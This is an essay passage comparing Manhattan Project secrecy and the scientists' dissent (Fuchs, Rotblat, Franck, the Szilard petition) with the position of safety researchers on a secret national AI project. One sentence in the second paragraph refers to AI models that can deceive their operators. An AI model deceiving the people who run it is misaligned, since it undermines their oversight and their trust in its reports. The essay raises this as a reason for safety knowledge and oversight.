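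The Manhattan Project admitted foreign scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British mission. Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, who was American by birth, did the same, so a citizenship rule would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow more open discussion among scientists at Los Alamos. Richard Feynman later described how secrecy at Oak Ridge left workers processing uranium without knowing how a chain reaction could start. They stored it in ways that could have caused a serious accident. It took a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, Emilio Segrè, to notice the danger, and Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to insist that the staff learn enough physics to work safely. An engineer with a security clearance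 who runs an AI model without understanding how models can deceive would be in a similar position to the Oak Ridge workers.

Rotblat had joined because of Germany's bomb program, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned it. People usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Security officers accused him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. His departure could not encourage others to follow, because they didn't know why he had left. In a 1985 essay he recalled that scientific curiosity had kept many colleagues at work, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

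Others stayed on the project and argued over how the bomb should be used. James Franck, a German-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on the condition that he could later put his views on the bomb to senior policymakers. In June 1945 he and six colleagues urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned of an arms race. In July Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender. Groves's office delayed the petition, which apparently never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

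Neither leaving nor staying changed that decision. But the dissenters who stayed gained detailed knowledge, and after the war many of them used it to campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Franck's bargain is the most useful precedent for a safety researcher considering a secret project, because he negotiated a right to be heard before he joined. But that was all he obtained, and an AI researcher would also want the power to stop a test, or at least to report a hazard outside the chain of command.

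The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways. Physicists who had fled Nazi Europe feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and their countries were already at war. Competition with China gives AI researchers a weaker reason to accept secrecy, and many of them come from China. The scientists who protested in 1945 objected mainly to how the government would use a weapon they understood well. An AI system could cause harm while its makers were still developing it, so safety researchers would need access throughout the work, not just a say in how the finished system is used.

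A physicist who refused to join the Manhattan Project in 1943 could not build an atomic bomb for another employer, but an alignment researcher who refused to join a national AI project, or failed to qualify for it, could work on similar models elsewhere unless the government shut down private development. Groves also started with almost no staff and could choose whom to recruit, while the leaders of a project assembled from today's labs would begin by deciding which of the labs' existing researchers could stay.
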